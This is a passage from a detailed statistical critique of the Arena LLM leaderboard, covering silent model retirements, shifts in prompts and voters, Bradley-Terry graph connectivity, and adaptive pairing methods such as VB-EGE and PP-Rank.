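Unlike the September 2025 policy, the April policy also includes a way to list a model shortly before its official release. The provider must make the model available in the site's direct chat, promise publicly to release it within two weeks of the score, and confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can evaluate it again. Arena requires the written confirmation only for these early listings.

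Arena has not adopted the audit's proposals for a cap or for full disclosure. Under its rules, providers may test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints", and receive the results privately. Readers can tell from the "preliminary" label that a new model's developer tested it before release, but the rules do not require anyone to disclose whether it was the only variant tested or the best of 27.

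## The retirement of 205 models while prompts changed

New votes can correct a lucky or unlucky rating only while the site still shows the model. After a model is retired, its last rating can stay on the leaderboard beside those of newer models. This had happened to most of the leaderboard by spring 2025. Singh and colleagues counted 243 public models, of which 205 averaged 10 or fewer battles between March 3 and April 23, although the site's public code listed only 47 models as retired.

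### How many retirements were silent

Singh and colleagues call all 205 retirements silent, meaning that the operators cut the models' sampling rates to almost zero without notice. But their appendix gives separate percentages for official and silent retirements, and these imply that about 38 of the 205 models were on the official list and about 167 were retired silently. The official list has 47 models, and the percentages do not account for the other nine. The table converts the percentages into approximate counts.

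| License | Models | Inactive | Officially retired | Silently retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 95 (80%) | 36 | 59 |
| Open-weight | 83 | 74 (89%) | 2 | 72 |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 36 (88%) | 0 | 36 |

The audit's main text instead gives 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for fully open-source ones. These figures are probably swapped, because 36 of 41 is 87.8% and no whole number of models out of 41 gives 89%.

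The operators retired open models of both kinds somewhat more often than proprietary ones, but a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The difference in notice is much bigger, since the official list included 36 of the 95 inactive proprietary models and only two of the 110 inactive open ones. One innocent explanation is that the operators have to record a retirement when a company shuts down an old model, whereas anyone can keep running a model with downloadable weights.

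Some of the 205 models may have stopped receiving battles without anyone deciding to retire them. The operators gave extra sampling weight to new models, including private variants, so the wave of private tests in March 2025 would have left fewer battles for older public models. A model's rating stops updating when it receives no new battles, whether or not the operators chose to retire it.

### The retirement rule

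An arena has good reasons to retire models. Companies shut down old versions, running a model costs money, and votes are limited. If a site with 10,000 votes a day showed all 243 models equally often, each would take part in about 82 battles a day, and a new model would need more than five weeks to reach 3,000 votes. With only the 38 active models, it would need less than six days.

The operators' December 2024 policy let them retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same price or less.

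Suppose a university lab releases one open model and never makes a successor. If both conditions must hold, the operators can never retire it. If either is enough, they can retire it once four providers offer something better for the same price. "And/or" usually means that either is enough, but that reading does not make the rule much easier to check. An open model has no single price, since hosting companies charge different amounts and the arena ran many models for free. The policy also did not define a "series" or say whether a one-point lead made a rival strictly better. Singh and colleagues report that some retired models did not meet the criteria, but this is hard to confirm for the same reasons.

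LMArena disputed several of the audit's other figures but not the retirement counts. It promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to "explicitly mark which models are retired". Its mid-2025 policy introduced a public list of models retired from battles, starting on June 15, 2025. LMArena also wrote in the policy that it might drop a model from the leaderboard one month after the model went offline, because accurate rankings depend on live comparisons.

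The current rule gives the operators more freedom. Arena reserves "the right to deprecate models" and lists possible reasons: a model is no longer publicly accessible, its series has a newer member, or several providers offer cheaper and strictly better models. The minimum of 3,000 votes is gone, and one newer model in the series is enough. Outsiders can look up whether Arena has retired a model, but they have no fixed criteria for judging whether it should have. Retirement can come quickly; according to LMArena's changelog, Meta's muse-spark joined the web development leaderboard on April 22, 2026 and left it on June 18.

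The policy no longer mentions removing models a month after they go offline. A provider must keep a newly listed model accessible for at least 30 days. After that, the model can become unavailable to the public while its rating stays in the table.

### How a rating goes out of date

The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit treats a vote from 2023 and a vote from 2026 as measurements of the same strengths. But a retired model's results reflect the prompts and voters from the period when it was active, and a new model's results reflect current ones. The fit compares the two through models that were paired with both.

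Suppose model R is as good as model S in English but 200 points weaker in other languages. While R is on the site, 80% of prompts are in English. R scores about 45% against S, which puts it 36 points behind. The operators then retire R, and the share of English prompts falls to 50%. A new model, N, is as good as S in every language, so the table shows N 36 points above R. If R were still competing, it would score 37% against either of them and be 92 points behind. The table overrates R by 56 points, and more votes for N or S cannot correct this.

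The error can also go the other way. A multilingual model that retired early would be underrated today.

### The change in prompts

Prompts on the site did change about this much. A plot by Singh and colleagues shows the share of English prompts falling from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. Their text reports a smaller change, with other languages rising from 23.9% to 43.5%. Either way, the English share fell by about 20 points or more.

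The mix of prompt languages changed unevenly. Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a leaderboard for them, but fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. The mix of languages a model faced therefore depended on which months it competed in, not only on whether it was old or new.

The audit's public records end in August 2024, so its later language figures come only from battles that included a Cohere model. This restriction should not distort the figures much if the site chose models without regard to the prompt. The earlier data are much larger and show many prompts in languages other than English. In the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyzes, 92% of which date from January to August 2024, English accounts for 57%.

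The operators can also change the mix of prompts. When they began counting votes from converted direct chats in May 2026, they reported in the changelog a shift toward coding, instruction following, and longer and harder prompts. They also added earlier votes from these chats, going back to March, but models retired before March have none of these votes.

### Voters who became harder to please

Voters, like prompts, may change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tests this with 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It uses only battles between models with fixed versions, such as dated releases and models with downloadable weights, and follows the same pairs over time. If two models stay the same, a change in their results must come from the voters, the prompts or the site.

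For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder prompts explain little of this. After the researchers accounted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the conversations, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. Changes in who voted don't fully explain it either, because individual voters, tracked by a scrambled version of their network address, also became harsher. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. The researchers infer that standards rose as AI models improved. That fits the data well, but we can't tell from the votes whether people expected more of the answers or just read them more closely.

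More reassuringly, voters who chose a winner in 2024 picked the stronger model about 66.5% of the time, with no upward or downward trend. That share had fallen by up to 9.4 points during 2023, when there were far fewer votes. The researchers acknowledge that a stable average can hide changes that cancel out. For example, if multilingual models won more often while English specialists won less often, the stronger models' overall share might not change.

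Rising standards can also shrink the gaps between ratings. In 2024 the share of votes that picked a winner fell by about 14 percentage points. If it fell from 71% to 56% for one pair, while the stronger model kept winning 66.5% of the decisive votes, that model's lead would shrink from about 83 rating points to 65. This counts every other vote as half a win for each side, as the researchers did in their ratings. Two models that retired early in the year would appear further apart than two equally different models that arrived later. The researchers did not test this effect on the leaderboard.

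### The four-model simulation

Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation how retirement and changing prompts can together alter a ranking. The simulation had four models, A to D, and two types of task. The table shows the first model's expected score in each pairing, counting a tie as half a win.

| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
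| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

D is the weakest model on Task 1. On Task 2 it beats B and C easily and loses only to A.

The simulation has 2,000 battles in two phases of 1,000. Most battles in the first phase use Task 1, and the mix then shifts toward Task 2. All four models, A to D, compete throughout in one scenario, while D retires after the first phase in the other. Singh and colleagues used the arena's own code to fit Bradley-Terry ratings to all 2,000 battles in each scenario. D's retirement moved A and D down the ranking and B and C up.

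This follows from the expected scores. Suppose 80% of battles in the first phase use Task 1, 80% in the second use Task 2, and all available pairs meet equally often within each phase. If all four models stay, the ranking is A, B, D, C. If D retires halfway, it is B, A, C, D, because B and C avoid losses to D on Task 2, A misses wins against D, and D is rated only on the first phase, its weaker one.

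Giving every pair equal total weight does not restore the first ranking. Reweighting can make D's battles count for more, but 80% of them are on Task 1. Arena's claim that reweighting keeps scores unbiased is therefore wrong here too, if the scores are meant to cover D's performance on current prompts.

### What the simulation proves

Singh and colleagues treat the order with all four models present as the true one. Whether that order is correct depends on which ranking we want to estimate. The next table uses the same assumptions and weights all pairs equally.

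| Target | Correct order |
|---|---|
| All four models, both tasks equally | A, B, D, C |
| All four models, second-phase prompts | A, D, B, C |
| A, B and C only, both tasks equally | B, A, C |
| A, B and C only, second-phase prompts | A, B, C |

Putting B above A is correct for someone who is choosing among the three remaining models and considers both tasks equally important. It is an error only if the target includes D's battles on the new tasks, which never took place. Those battles would matter because A's greatest strength on Task 2 is beating D. It is debatable whether a live leaderboard should give A credit for beating a model that nobody can use any more. The case for including D is much stronger if it is an open model that people still download.

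The second row shows that ratings can be out of date even when every model stays active. D should rank second on second-phase prompts, but the fit to all 2,000 battles ranks it third because half of the votes come from the earlier prompt mix.

The simulation shows that retirement can change a ranking when prompts change, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. B goes from about 380 points ahead of D on one task to 240 behind on the other, and Singh and colleagues do not show that real models differ this much between kinds of prompt. Under the assumptions above, A leads B by only about 9 points when all four models stay. The standard error of that gap is about 13 points after 2,000 battles, so B would come first by chance in roughly one run in four even without a retirement.

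### Keeping old models in play

One remedy is to keep showing a selection of old models at a low rate. If ten models each appeared in 1% of battles, they would fill only 5% of the places. On a site with 10,000 votes a day, each would collect about 3,000 votes a month, enough for a margin of about ±12 points.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* supports this idea for "both are bad" votes. For 18 frequently shown models, the researchers estimated the monthly drift from battles between other models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise in these votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Old models can therefore reveal a change that affects all models, but they can't show how a particular retired model would do on new prompts.

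That would require the operators to bring the model back for a while, as they did with the March version of GPT-4 in 2023. About 1,000 votes are enough to detect a large error. Operators can always bring back an open-weight model, but they can't bring back a proprietary one after its company shuts it down.

Each vote has to be weighted in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing its pair at the time. Suppose the simulation kept D in the second phase at a tenth of its normal rate, giving it 50 battles instead of 500. If the weights depended only on each pair's total number of votes, the first phase would still dominate D's record. Weighting by the chance at the time makes D's 50 later battles count ten times as much as they otherwise would, which corrects the bias but makes the ratings noisier.

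### Using recent votes or ratings that change

Fitting only recent votes is simpler. In the simulation, a fit to the second phase alone ranks A, B and C correctly for current prompts. D gets no rating, which is arguably less misleading than an outdated one. Using fewer votes also widens the intervals. Arena has done something similar for individual models. On July 12, 2026, it recalculated the scores of claude-fable-5 on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward, without stating a reason in the changelog.

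A less drastic method lets each model's strength vary from month to month. The fit then minimizes

$$\text{loss over all votes} + \lambda \sum_{i,t} \big(\xi_{i,t+1} - \xi_{i,t}\big)^2$$

where ξ is the strength of model i in month t. The second term penalizes large changes between months, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. If λ is very large, each model has almost the same strength throughout, as in the ordinary fit. If λ is zero, the operator gets a separate ranking for each month. Values in between use older votes to steady the current ratings without treating them as fully up to date.

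This works well for models that keep competing. A retired model gets no new votes, so the penalty holds it at its last estimated strength. The operator could widen its interval over time, but would have to guess how quickly. The links between months also depend on models that were active in both, so the method works better if some old models remain active.

If mainly the prompts have changed, the operator can also estimate a separate rating for each kind of prompt and combine the ratings in today's proportions. In the simulation, D would have about 100 battles on Task 2 before it retired. The margin would be almost ±70 points, which is wide but narrow enough to show that D is much better on that task. This method can't correct for changes in the voters, and it fails if the model had no battles on the new kind of prompt.

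### Retiring the bottom 30% of each license group

Singh and colleagues propose that once rankings have settled, the operators should retire the bottom 30% of proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source models separately. Applied once to the 243 models in the audit, this rule would retire about 36 proprietary, 25 open-weight and 12 fully open-source models. It is much easier to check than the old rule, and it would stop the operators from retiring a larger share of one group than another. But they would retire some proprietary models while keeping weaker open ones, so visitors would see more weak answers.

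The proposal doesn't solve the problem in the simulation. D ranks last of the four models after the first phase, so if all four belonged to the same license group, a rule that removed the bottom 30% would retire D when the simulation does, just before the prompts change in its favor. Any rule based on current scores removes models that do badly on current prompts, including those that would have done well on later prompts. An operator who adopted the proposal would still need to retest some retired models, or at least show the date of each model's last votes next to its rating.

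## A comparison graph that splits in two

Retesting old models also renews their links to new ones. Singh and colleagues warn that if the operators remove too many models, the comparison graph could split into separate parts, leaving ratings in different parts without a common scale.

### Ford's condition

In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford Jr. worked out when a set of results is enough to determine Bradley-Terry ratings. However we divide the models into two groups, at least one model in each group must have beaten a model in the other. According to Fang and colleagues, exactly one finite set of strengths fits the votes best, apart from the arbitrary zero point, if and only if this condition holds.

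*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), a design for an arena of computer-using agents, gives an equivalent condition, that every competitor must have both a chain of wins and a chain of losses leading to every other. To check this, we can start from any model, list the models it has beaten, add the models they have beaten, and continue until the list stops growing. We then do the same with losses. The condition holds if both lists include every model.

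The condition can hold even if most pairs of models are never compared directly. A single tie between a model in one group and a model in another also satisfies it for those two groups, because the arena counts a tie as half a win for each model.

### Two ways to fail with four models

Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 battles, C beats D in 64 of 100, and no other pairs meet. The fit puts A 100 points above B and C 100 points above D, but the votes contain no information about how the two pairs compare. Adding 500 points to both C and D would leave the probability of every vote unchanged. More votes within the pairs would not help. Infinitely many sets of ratings therefore fit the votes equally well, and each is a maximum-likelihood estimate, although Singh and colleagues write that none exists in this case.

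If A and C then fight ten battles and A wins them all, the graph is connected, but A's pair has all the wins against C's pair.

| A's assumed lead over C | Probability that A wins all ten battles |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 1% |
| 400 points | 39% |
| 800 points | 91% |
| 1,200 points | 99% |

Because A won all ten battles against C, a larger lead for A always fits the results better, so no finite lead is best. The fit would put A about 511 points ahead if C had tied one of the battles, or 382 points ahead if C had won one.

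### Why software may still return ratings

A rating program may not report a problem in either case. These programs usually start with equal strengths and adjust them step by step until the fit stops improving. choix, a general-purpose ranking library, starts every item at zero by default.

*How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* describes Clayton's rewrite of the arena's older public code. Each vote changes the two models' ratings by equal and opposite amounts, so votes within a pair cannot change the pair's average. If all four models start at zero, both pairs still average zero after the votes. The function in the operators' 2024 notebook, which bryanyzhu (2024) reproduces in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, has a default initial rating of 1,000. On that scale, A and C would get 1,050 and B and D would get 950. A and C look equally good only because of the starting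 values.

The confidence intervals would not reveal the problem either. The older code used bootstrapping, and if every refit started from zero, each pair's ratings would average 1,000 in every refit. The program would print A and C at about 1,050 ± 35, although the data would not determine the gap between them.

When all the crossing wins go one way, the program stops once further improvements are small enough to ignore, so the size of A's lead depends on the stopping rule. If the program stops when the slope falls below a set tolerance, making the tolerance 100 times stricter adds about 800 points to that lead.

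Fang and colleagues mention the common remedy of adding a penalty for large strengths. This always produces one finite answer, but the penalty determines whatever the votes don't. With only two models and a 10–0 record, a penalty of 0.5 times the sum of the squared strengths puts the winner 370 points ahead. A penalty one tenth as large puts it 680 points ahead. In the example with two separate pairs, the penalty gives both pairs the same average, just as the starting values did. Arena's description of an extended version of its score includes an optional penalty.

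According to LMArena, the operators' current package, Arena-Rank, calculates intervals with a formula instead of bootstrapping. The usual formula inverts a matrix that records how much information the votes contain. If the graph is split, this matrix has no ordinary inverse, so a program might stop with an error. If it used a pseudo-inverse, a common substitute, it would again print narrow intervals. Neither Clayton's account nor LMArena's announcement mentions a test for connectedness, so finite ratings and narrow intervals do not prove that the graph is connected.

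### Links as electrical conductors

Even in a connected graph, some differences between models can be very uncertain. Fang and colleagues describe the information in the votes as a weighted graph Laplacian, a matrix that also describes networks of electrical resistors. Each link conducts in proportion to

$$n\,p\,(1-p)$$

where n is the number of votes on the pair and p is the probability that one of the two models wins. The variance of the estimated difference between two models equals the electrical resistance between them. In rating points,

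$$\text{standard error of the difference} = 173.7\,\sqrt{\text{resistance}}$$

For a single link, this gives the standard-error formula from the first section. Each extra link in a chain adds uncertainty because resistances add in series, while each extra parallel route reduces it because conductances add in parallel.

| Votes connecting the two models, all between equals | Standard error | 95% margin |
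|---|---|---|
| One link with 50 votes | 49 points | ±96 |
| One link with 1,000 votes | 11 points | ±22 |
| One link with 5,000 votes | 5 points | ±10 |
| Chain of five links with 1,000 votes each | 25 points | ±48 |
| The same chain plus 1,000 direct votes | 10 points | ±20 |

If only one pair of models connects two groups, and that pair has 50 votes, every comparison between the groups has a margin of error of at least ±96 points. Millions of votes within each group cannot lower that minimum, but 5,000 votes on the connecting pair would lower it to about ±10.

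The effect of extra votes also depends on where an operator adds them. In the chain of five links, another 1,000 votes on one of the existing links would reduce the standard error only from 25 to 23 points, while 1,000 votes directly comparing the two end models would reduce it to 10.

A single connecting pair can also bias the ratings. If the two connected models are versions of the same model, their direct battles may be unusually decisive. With the multiplier of 1.37 estimated from the arena's 2024 votes, a true gap of 50 points would appear as 68.5, and every comparison between the two groups would be off by 18.5 points. Reweighting could not correct this, because no other votes compare models across the groups.

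### The audit's seven-model simulation

Singh and colleagues use "sparse" and "disconnected" interchangeably. A graph is sparse if few of the possible pairs have met, and disconnected if some pairs of models aren't linked by any chain of battles. If 427 models were arranged in a line and each had met only its neighbors, only 426 of the 90,951 possible pairs would have met, but the graph would be connected. If the models were instead split into two separate halves, and every pair within each half had met, about half of all pairs would have met, but the graph would be disconnected.

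The audit's chess example has the same problem. Singh and colleagues write that we can no longer reliably compare Tom with Ronald if Ronald has never played anyone who has played Tom. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a longer chain of opponents also allows a comparison, though a less precise one.

To show the risk, they simulated seven models with these true ratings:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
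|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rating | 1450 | 1390 | 1250 | 1200 | 1101 | 1150 | 1000 |

Each of the two scenarios had 2,000 generated battles without ties, and the ratings were fitted with the arena's own code. In the dense scenario, every model could meet every other. In the restricted one, each model met only some of the others, and models A and B met 437 times, with A winning 266. The dense scenario produced the correct ranking, while the restricted one ranked A, B and C correctly but misplaced D, E, F and G.

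The restricted graph was probably sparse but connected. If it had been split, code that starts from equal ratings would have given each part the same average rating. If win rates had exactly matched the true ratings, no split into two parts would have left the top three models in the right places and all four others in the wrong ones. Random variation in the results could still have produced this pattern, even in a split graph.

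The artificial votes in the simulation follow the Bradley-Terry model, so wrong ranks in a connected graph are chance errors that enough battles would correct. A split graph would stay split however many battles were added within its parts.

Chance errors are quite likely here because D, F and E are only about 50 points apart. If the dense scenario spread its battles evenly, the difference between two middling models would have a standard error of about 20 points, and two models 50 points apart would be ranked in the wrong order about 1% of the time. If two such models were connected only by a chain of three links with 150 votes each, the standard error would be about 49 points, and the order would be wrong about 15% of the time. Singh and colleagues report ranks from one set of battles per scenario, without confidence intervals, so it is unclear how large this risk is even for these seven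 models.

### Whether retirement can break the graph

Singh and colleagues argue that the arena's graph could become disconnected because the operators have retired so many models. But retirement only stops new links from forming. The old votes normally stay in the fit, so a retired model's earlier battles still influence the scores, as they acknowledge. Kovuru and Jannu make this an explicit rule. When they remove an agent from the leaderboard, its old battles still count toward its opponents' ratings.

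A connected graph therefore stays connected if every new model is compared with at least one model already in it, however many models the operators retire. Retirement alone could split the graph only if the operators replaced all the active models at once.

Old and new models don't need to overlap for long. On a site with 10,000 votes a day, where ten old models and thirty new ones are active and all pairs are equally likely, about 3,800 of the day's battles would be between an old model and a new one. If the two groups were about equally strong, one such day would be enough to compare their average ratings to within about 11 points.

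The links between old and new models weaken if the operators keep only a few old models and rarely show them. They also weaken if the new models are much stronger, because lopsided battles carry less information. After several generations, the first and last models may be connected only through a long chain of intermediate models. Fang and colleagues show a similar pattern in professional tennis, where the graph of matches forms clusters by period. We can compare champions from different eras only through players whose careers overlapped.

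Singh and colleagues say that their proposal to retire the bottom 30% of each license group would keep the graph connected. But connectivity depends on battles between old and new models, and an operator could retire equal shares of each group and still leave few of them.

### Fits that leave out votes

The graph is more likely to split when the operator leaves votes out of the fit. If the fit uses only votes since July, a model last shown in June has no links. Two models that are still active may also lose the older opponents that connected them. An operator who fits only recent votes should check that the remaining graph is connected.

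Tables for one subject or language also use fewer votes. A category with one in a thousand of Arena's 9.2 million text votes would have about 9,200, or an average of 43 battles for each of the 427 models. That would be plenty if the pairs were random, because by a standard result on random graphs, 427 models have about a 95% chance of forming a connected graph once the average model has met nine others. The main risk is that the votes cluster by period, or that a few models have hardly any battles in the category.

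Such a model could easily fail the other half of Ford's condition. Ignoring ties, a model that wins 80% of its battles has about a one-in-three chance of winning its first five. If it does, the votes give it no finite rating. The chance of winning all of its first 20 is about 1%, and even one tie prevents the problem.

The same check applies to each of Arena's leaderboards, such as those for code and images. Their graphs can also gain links when the operators count votes from elsewhere. On October 26, 2026, for example, LMArena began adding image battles from its agent mode to the image leaderboard.

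### What is known about the real graph

Clayton's account contains indirect evidence that the arena's graph was well connected when he worked on it. The data covered all 138 models that the site had shown to users, with about 1.7 million votes. He merged identical records, which left about 22,000 combinations of first model, second model and result. Each pair can account for at most six combinations, because it can appear in two orders with three possible results. So at least about 3,600 of the 9,453 possible pairs must have met, and models had at least 52 opponents on average.

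*Similar Models, Broken Odds* gives a stricter count for the votes up to August 2024. Among 129 models, 2,650 pairs had at least 50 votes that were not ties. The average model had about 41 opponents with that many votes.

The 2024 graph was almost certainly connected, although neither count proves it. Two separate groups of 69 models could contain up to 4,692 pairs, but the site would have had to go more than a year without pairing models from different groups. That is very unlikely when it draws models at random from a changing list. Most models were also far from being disconnected from the rest of the graph.

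These counts don't cover the 427 models in the November 2026 table or show how many votes connect its oldest models to its newest. Outsiders can check only the votes that Arena releases. If a public sample contains every model and is connected, the full graph must be connected too, but the unreleased votes might still connect a sample that is disconnected. The operators could settle the question by publishing the number of votes for each pair of models, without releasing any conversations.

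### What a reference model does

Even with a connected graph, the operator has to choose the overall level of the ratings. Huang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena did this by fixing one model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114 points. After the fit, the code adds the same constant to every rating so that Mixtral gets this score. Setting Mixtral at 1,214 would raise every rating by 100 points without changing the order or any predicted win rate. Huang and colleagues set Mixtral to zero in their own analysis and get the same rankings.

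Ratings with different reference points are not comparable. In the example on the LMArena package's download page, the top model is rated 1,124, while the leader of the November 2026 table is rated 1,527. The example doesn't name a reference model, so the 403-point difference does not mean that the newer leader is that much better.

Using a reference model also can't establish the gap between the two parts of a split graph, because it only adds the same constant to both parts. The reference model's score stays the same even if its strength relative to other models changes. If voters' preferences changed and Mixtral, the reference model, dropped 20 points relative to all the others, its score would stay at 1,114 and theirs would rise by 20.

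The choice of reference can affect the printed intervals, though. Suppose 50 evenly split votes connect two groups, and the reference model is in the first group. If the operator treats the reference model's rating as exact, every model in the second group has a margin of at least ±96 points. If the operator instead fixes the average rating of all models, and the groups are equally large, the connection adds about ±48 points to each model's margin. The uncertainty of the difference between any two models is the same either way.

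This affects the published ranks because Arena derives each model's rank spread from the models' own intervals. Two models in the second group might have a clear 20-point difference after thousands of direct battles, but with margins of ±96, their intervals would overlap almost completely and the rank spreads would show them as tied.

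## Adaptive pairing schemes of 2026

Wide intervals can make published ranks almost useless for choosing a model. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, by Gabriel Sargent and colleagues, reports that in October 2026 the leading model in Arena's mathematics table had a possible rank anywhere from 1 to 29, so as many as 28 others might be better. The top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

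Halving the intervals would take four times as many votes. The operator can't make visitors ask more mathematics questions, but it can choose more carefully which models answer them. Adaptive pairing uses earlier votes to choose the next pair. Chatbot Arena's 2024 formula did this to narrow the interval around every pair's win rate. Several schemes from 2026 have other goals, and the best pairs depend on the goal.

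Suppose an operator has ten models and only wants to know which is best. If all 45 pairs meet equally often, 62% of battles involve neither of the two strongest models. Those battles help rank all ten models but add little information about which one is best.

### Ranking a whole list from few comparisons

In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) aim to rank a whole list with as few comparisons as possible. They study school assessment, where examiners compare pairs of essays, but use the same basic model as the arena. Their Bayesian version starts with a bell curve of plausible strengths for each item and updates it after every comparison, so even an item that has never lost gets a finite rating.

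Jayasinghe and colleagues test two kinds of pairing rule. An entropy rule picks the pair whose winner is hardest to predict. A knowledge-gradient rule calculates how much one more comparison of each pair would add if either item won, weights the two results by their probabilities, and picks the pair with the largest expected gain. The researchers measure this gain in three ways: the expected change in the order, the drop in uncertainty about ranks, and how clearly the strengths separate.

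Looking ahead takes a lot of computing. Twenty items form 190 pairs, each with two possible outcomes, so a direct calculation needs 380 refits before every comparison. For the 427 models in Arena's text table, it would need 181,902 refits. Jayasinghe and colleagues avoid the refits with a quick approximation.

They justify the extra work with a five-item example. A and B are clearly the best two, but their order is unknown. E has lost to its opponents and has never met C. An entropy rule might pair C with E because they have no results together, although pairing A with B would be more useful. The example is a good argument against treating each pair separately, but a weaker one against using entropy with a Bradley-Terry model, which can already predict from E's losses that C would probably win.

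In simulations with 5 to 25 items and 5 to 30 comparisons per item, the Bayesian Bradley-Terry model generally recovered the order better than an older Bayesian method that models each pair separately. The simple entropy rule did best at low to moderate noise, but the look-ahead rule based on separation gave better rankings at the highest noise levels. The experiments measure accuracy for a fixed number of comparisons, so they don't directly show how many votes these methods would save.

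Arena votes are probably noisier than any of these simulations. Given the stated spread of abilities, the stronger item should win roughly 80% of randomly chosen comparisons even at the highest noise setting. In 2024, arena voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model only about 66.5% of the time. The result at the highest noise setting is therefore the most relevant to an arena operator.

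### Finding models that no rival beats at everything

In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) ask which models have no rival that is better on every criterion, a set economists call the Pareto frontier. The best model at code belongs to this set even if it writes poor essays.

Their method, VB-EGE, works in rounds:

1. Every undecided model gets the same number of new battles on each criterion.
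2. The software draws the opponents at random from the full list and calculates each model's average win rate.
3. It drops a model if a rival leads it on every criterion by a wide enough margin, and accepts a model if its place on the frontier is clear.
4. The next round collects more votes, but only for the models that remain undecided.

Models that have left the search still serve as opponents. If they didn't, the remaining models would face a different set of opponents each time a model left, and their average win rates from before and after would not be comparable.

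Shan and colleagues tested the method on stored votes from three arena datasets, leaving out ties. Whenever the method selected a battle, their program drew a stored result for that pair and criterion, and it could draw the same result again later.

| Stored votes | Models | Criteria | Usable records | Average records per pair and criterion | Models on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 35 | 5 | 73,135 | 25 | 3 |
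| Web search | 8 | 9 | 4,305 | 17 | 5 |
| Images | 12 | 8 | 23,458 | 44 | 3 |

VB-EGE and three methods that spread battles uniformly throughout all found the frontier in all 100 trials on each dataset, but the uniform methods needed between 1.2 and 301 times as many comparisons. A crude method that estimates win rates directly from uniformly drawn pairs had the largest ratio. A method that fits Bradley-Terry ratings to the same kind of data needed 1.2 to 18 times as many comparisons as VB-EGE. Adaptive pairing therefore saved about 17% of comparisons in the least favorable case.

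This test treats the frontier in the stored votes as correct. That frontier is itself uncertain, because the search data has only 17 records for the average pair and criterion. The test shows that VB-EGE can recover the dataset's frontier with fewer draws, but not that this frontier is right.

The method also needs a very large number of votes. With 35 models, five criteria and the default settings, it collects 1,504 results for each model on each criterion by the end of the third round. That is about 263,000 battles if no model has left the search, and the method can then settle only margins above about 25 percentage points. The replay could use more battles than the dataset contains because it reused old results, which a live site could not do.

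Adaptive pairing saves votes only when some decisions are easier than others. In simulations where every inferior model was equally hard to rule out, VB-EGE did about as well as the uniform method most similar to it. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) likewise found that uniform sampling sometimes outperformed more adaptive rules, though their experiments used synthetic test sets instead of battles.

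### When one comparison takes minutes of computing

Kovuru and Jannu's CoArena, an arena for computer-using agents, is limited instead by how many battles it can run. Two agents carry out a visitor's task on separate virtual desktops, and a person then compares the results. In the designers' illustrative example, a battle takes 6.8 minutes on average and four can run at once, so the site can complete at most about 35 an hour.

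The software favors agents with few battles, giving each a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+\kappa}}$$

where n is the number of rated battles the agent has had and κ (kappa) is 4. A new agent has a weight of 0.5 and one with 96 battles has a weight of 0.1, so the new agent is five times as likely to come up. The software then prefers an opponent with a similar rating, because an even match carries more information for the same amount of computing.

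At 12 tasks an hour, the rate in the example, a site with 20 agents would give each about 29 battles a day. Each agent would need about five weeks to reach 1,000 battles and a margin of ±22 points. An efficient pairing rule would be valuable here, but Kovuru and Jannu don't measure how much theirs reduces the number of battles needed. They don't compare it with any other rule, and their simulation of the ratings draws all pairs uniformly. The simulation shows one agent's margin narrowing from ±112 points after 100 votes to ±41 after 600, which would happen under any reasonable rule.

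### Why adaptive votes need different intervals

An ordinary confidence interval is based on the assumption that the schedule of battles is unrelated to the results. Adaptive pairing breaks this assumption, because an unlucky start can change how many votes a model gets later. The problem is already known in school assessment, and Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning by Bramley, a researcher in that field, that adaptive pairing artificially inflates the usual reliability statistics.

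Weighting each vote by the inverse of its draw probability largely solves the problem. Each error in the weighted votes then averages zero given everything that came before, which makes the running sum of the errors a martingale. This sum follows a bell curve even though the votes are not independent, provided that the draw probabilities settle down over time and never fall below a fixed minimum, the two conditions in the 2024 paper.

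### PP-Rank: adding an AI judge

PP-Rank, a method by Sargent and colleagues, combines this weighting with predictions from an AI judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person. An AI judge can compare far more answers than visitors can, but its choices may differ from theirs. PP-Rank uses the judge's predictions to make estimates more precise and the human votes to correct the judge's bias.

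For the win rate of model A over model B, the estimate with full trust in the judge is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbb{1}\{A_t=a\}}{\pi_t(a)}\big(Y_t-f(X_t)\big)$$

The first term is the judge's average prediction f over N prompts without human votes. The second is the judge's average error over the T battles with human votes, weighted to correct for uneven pairing. In each battle between A and B (pair a), Y is 1 if the visitor preferred A, f is the judge's prediction, and π is the probability that the software drew the pair.

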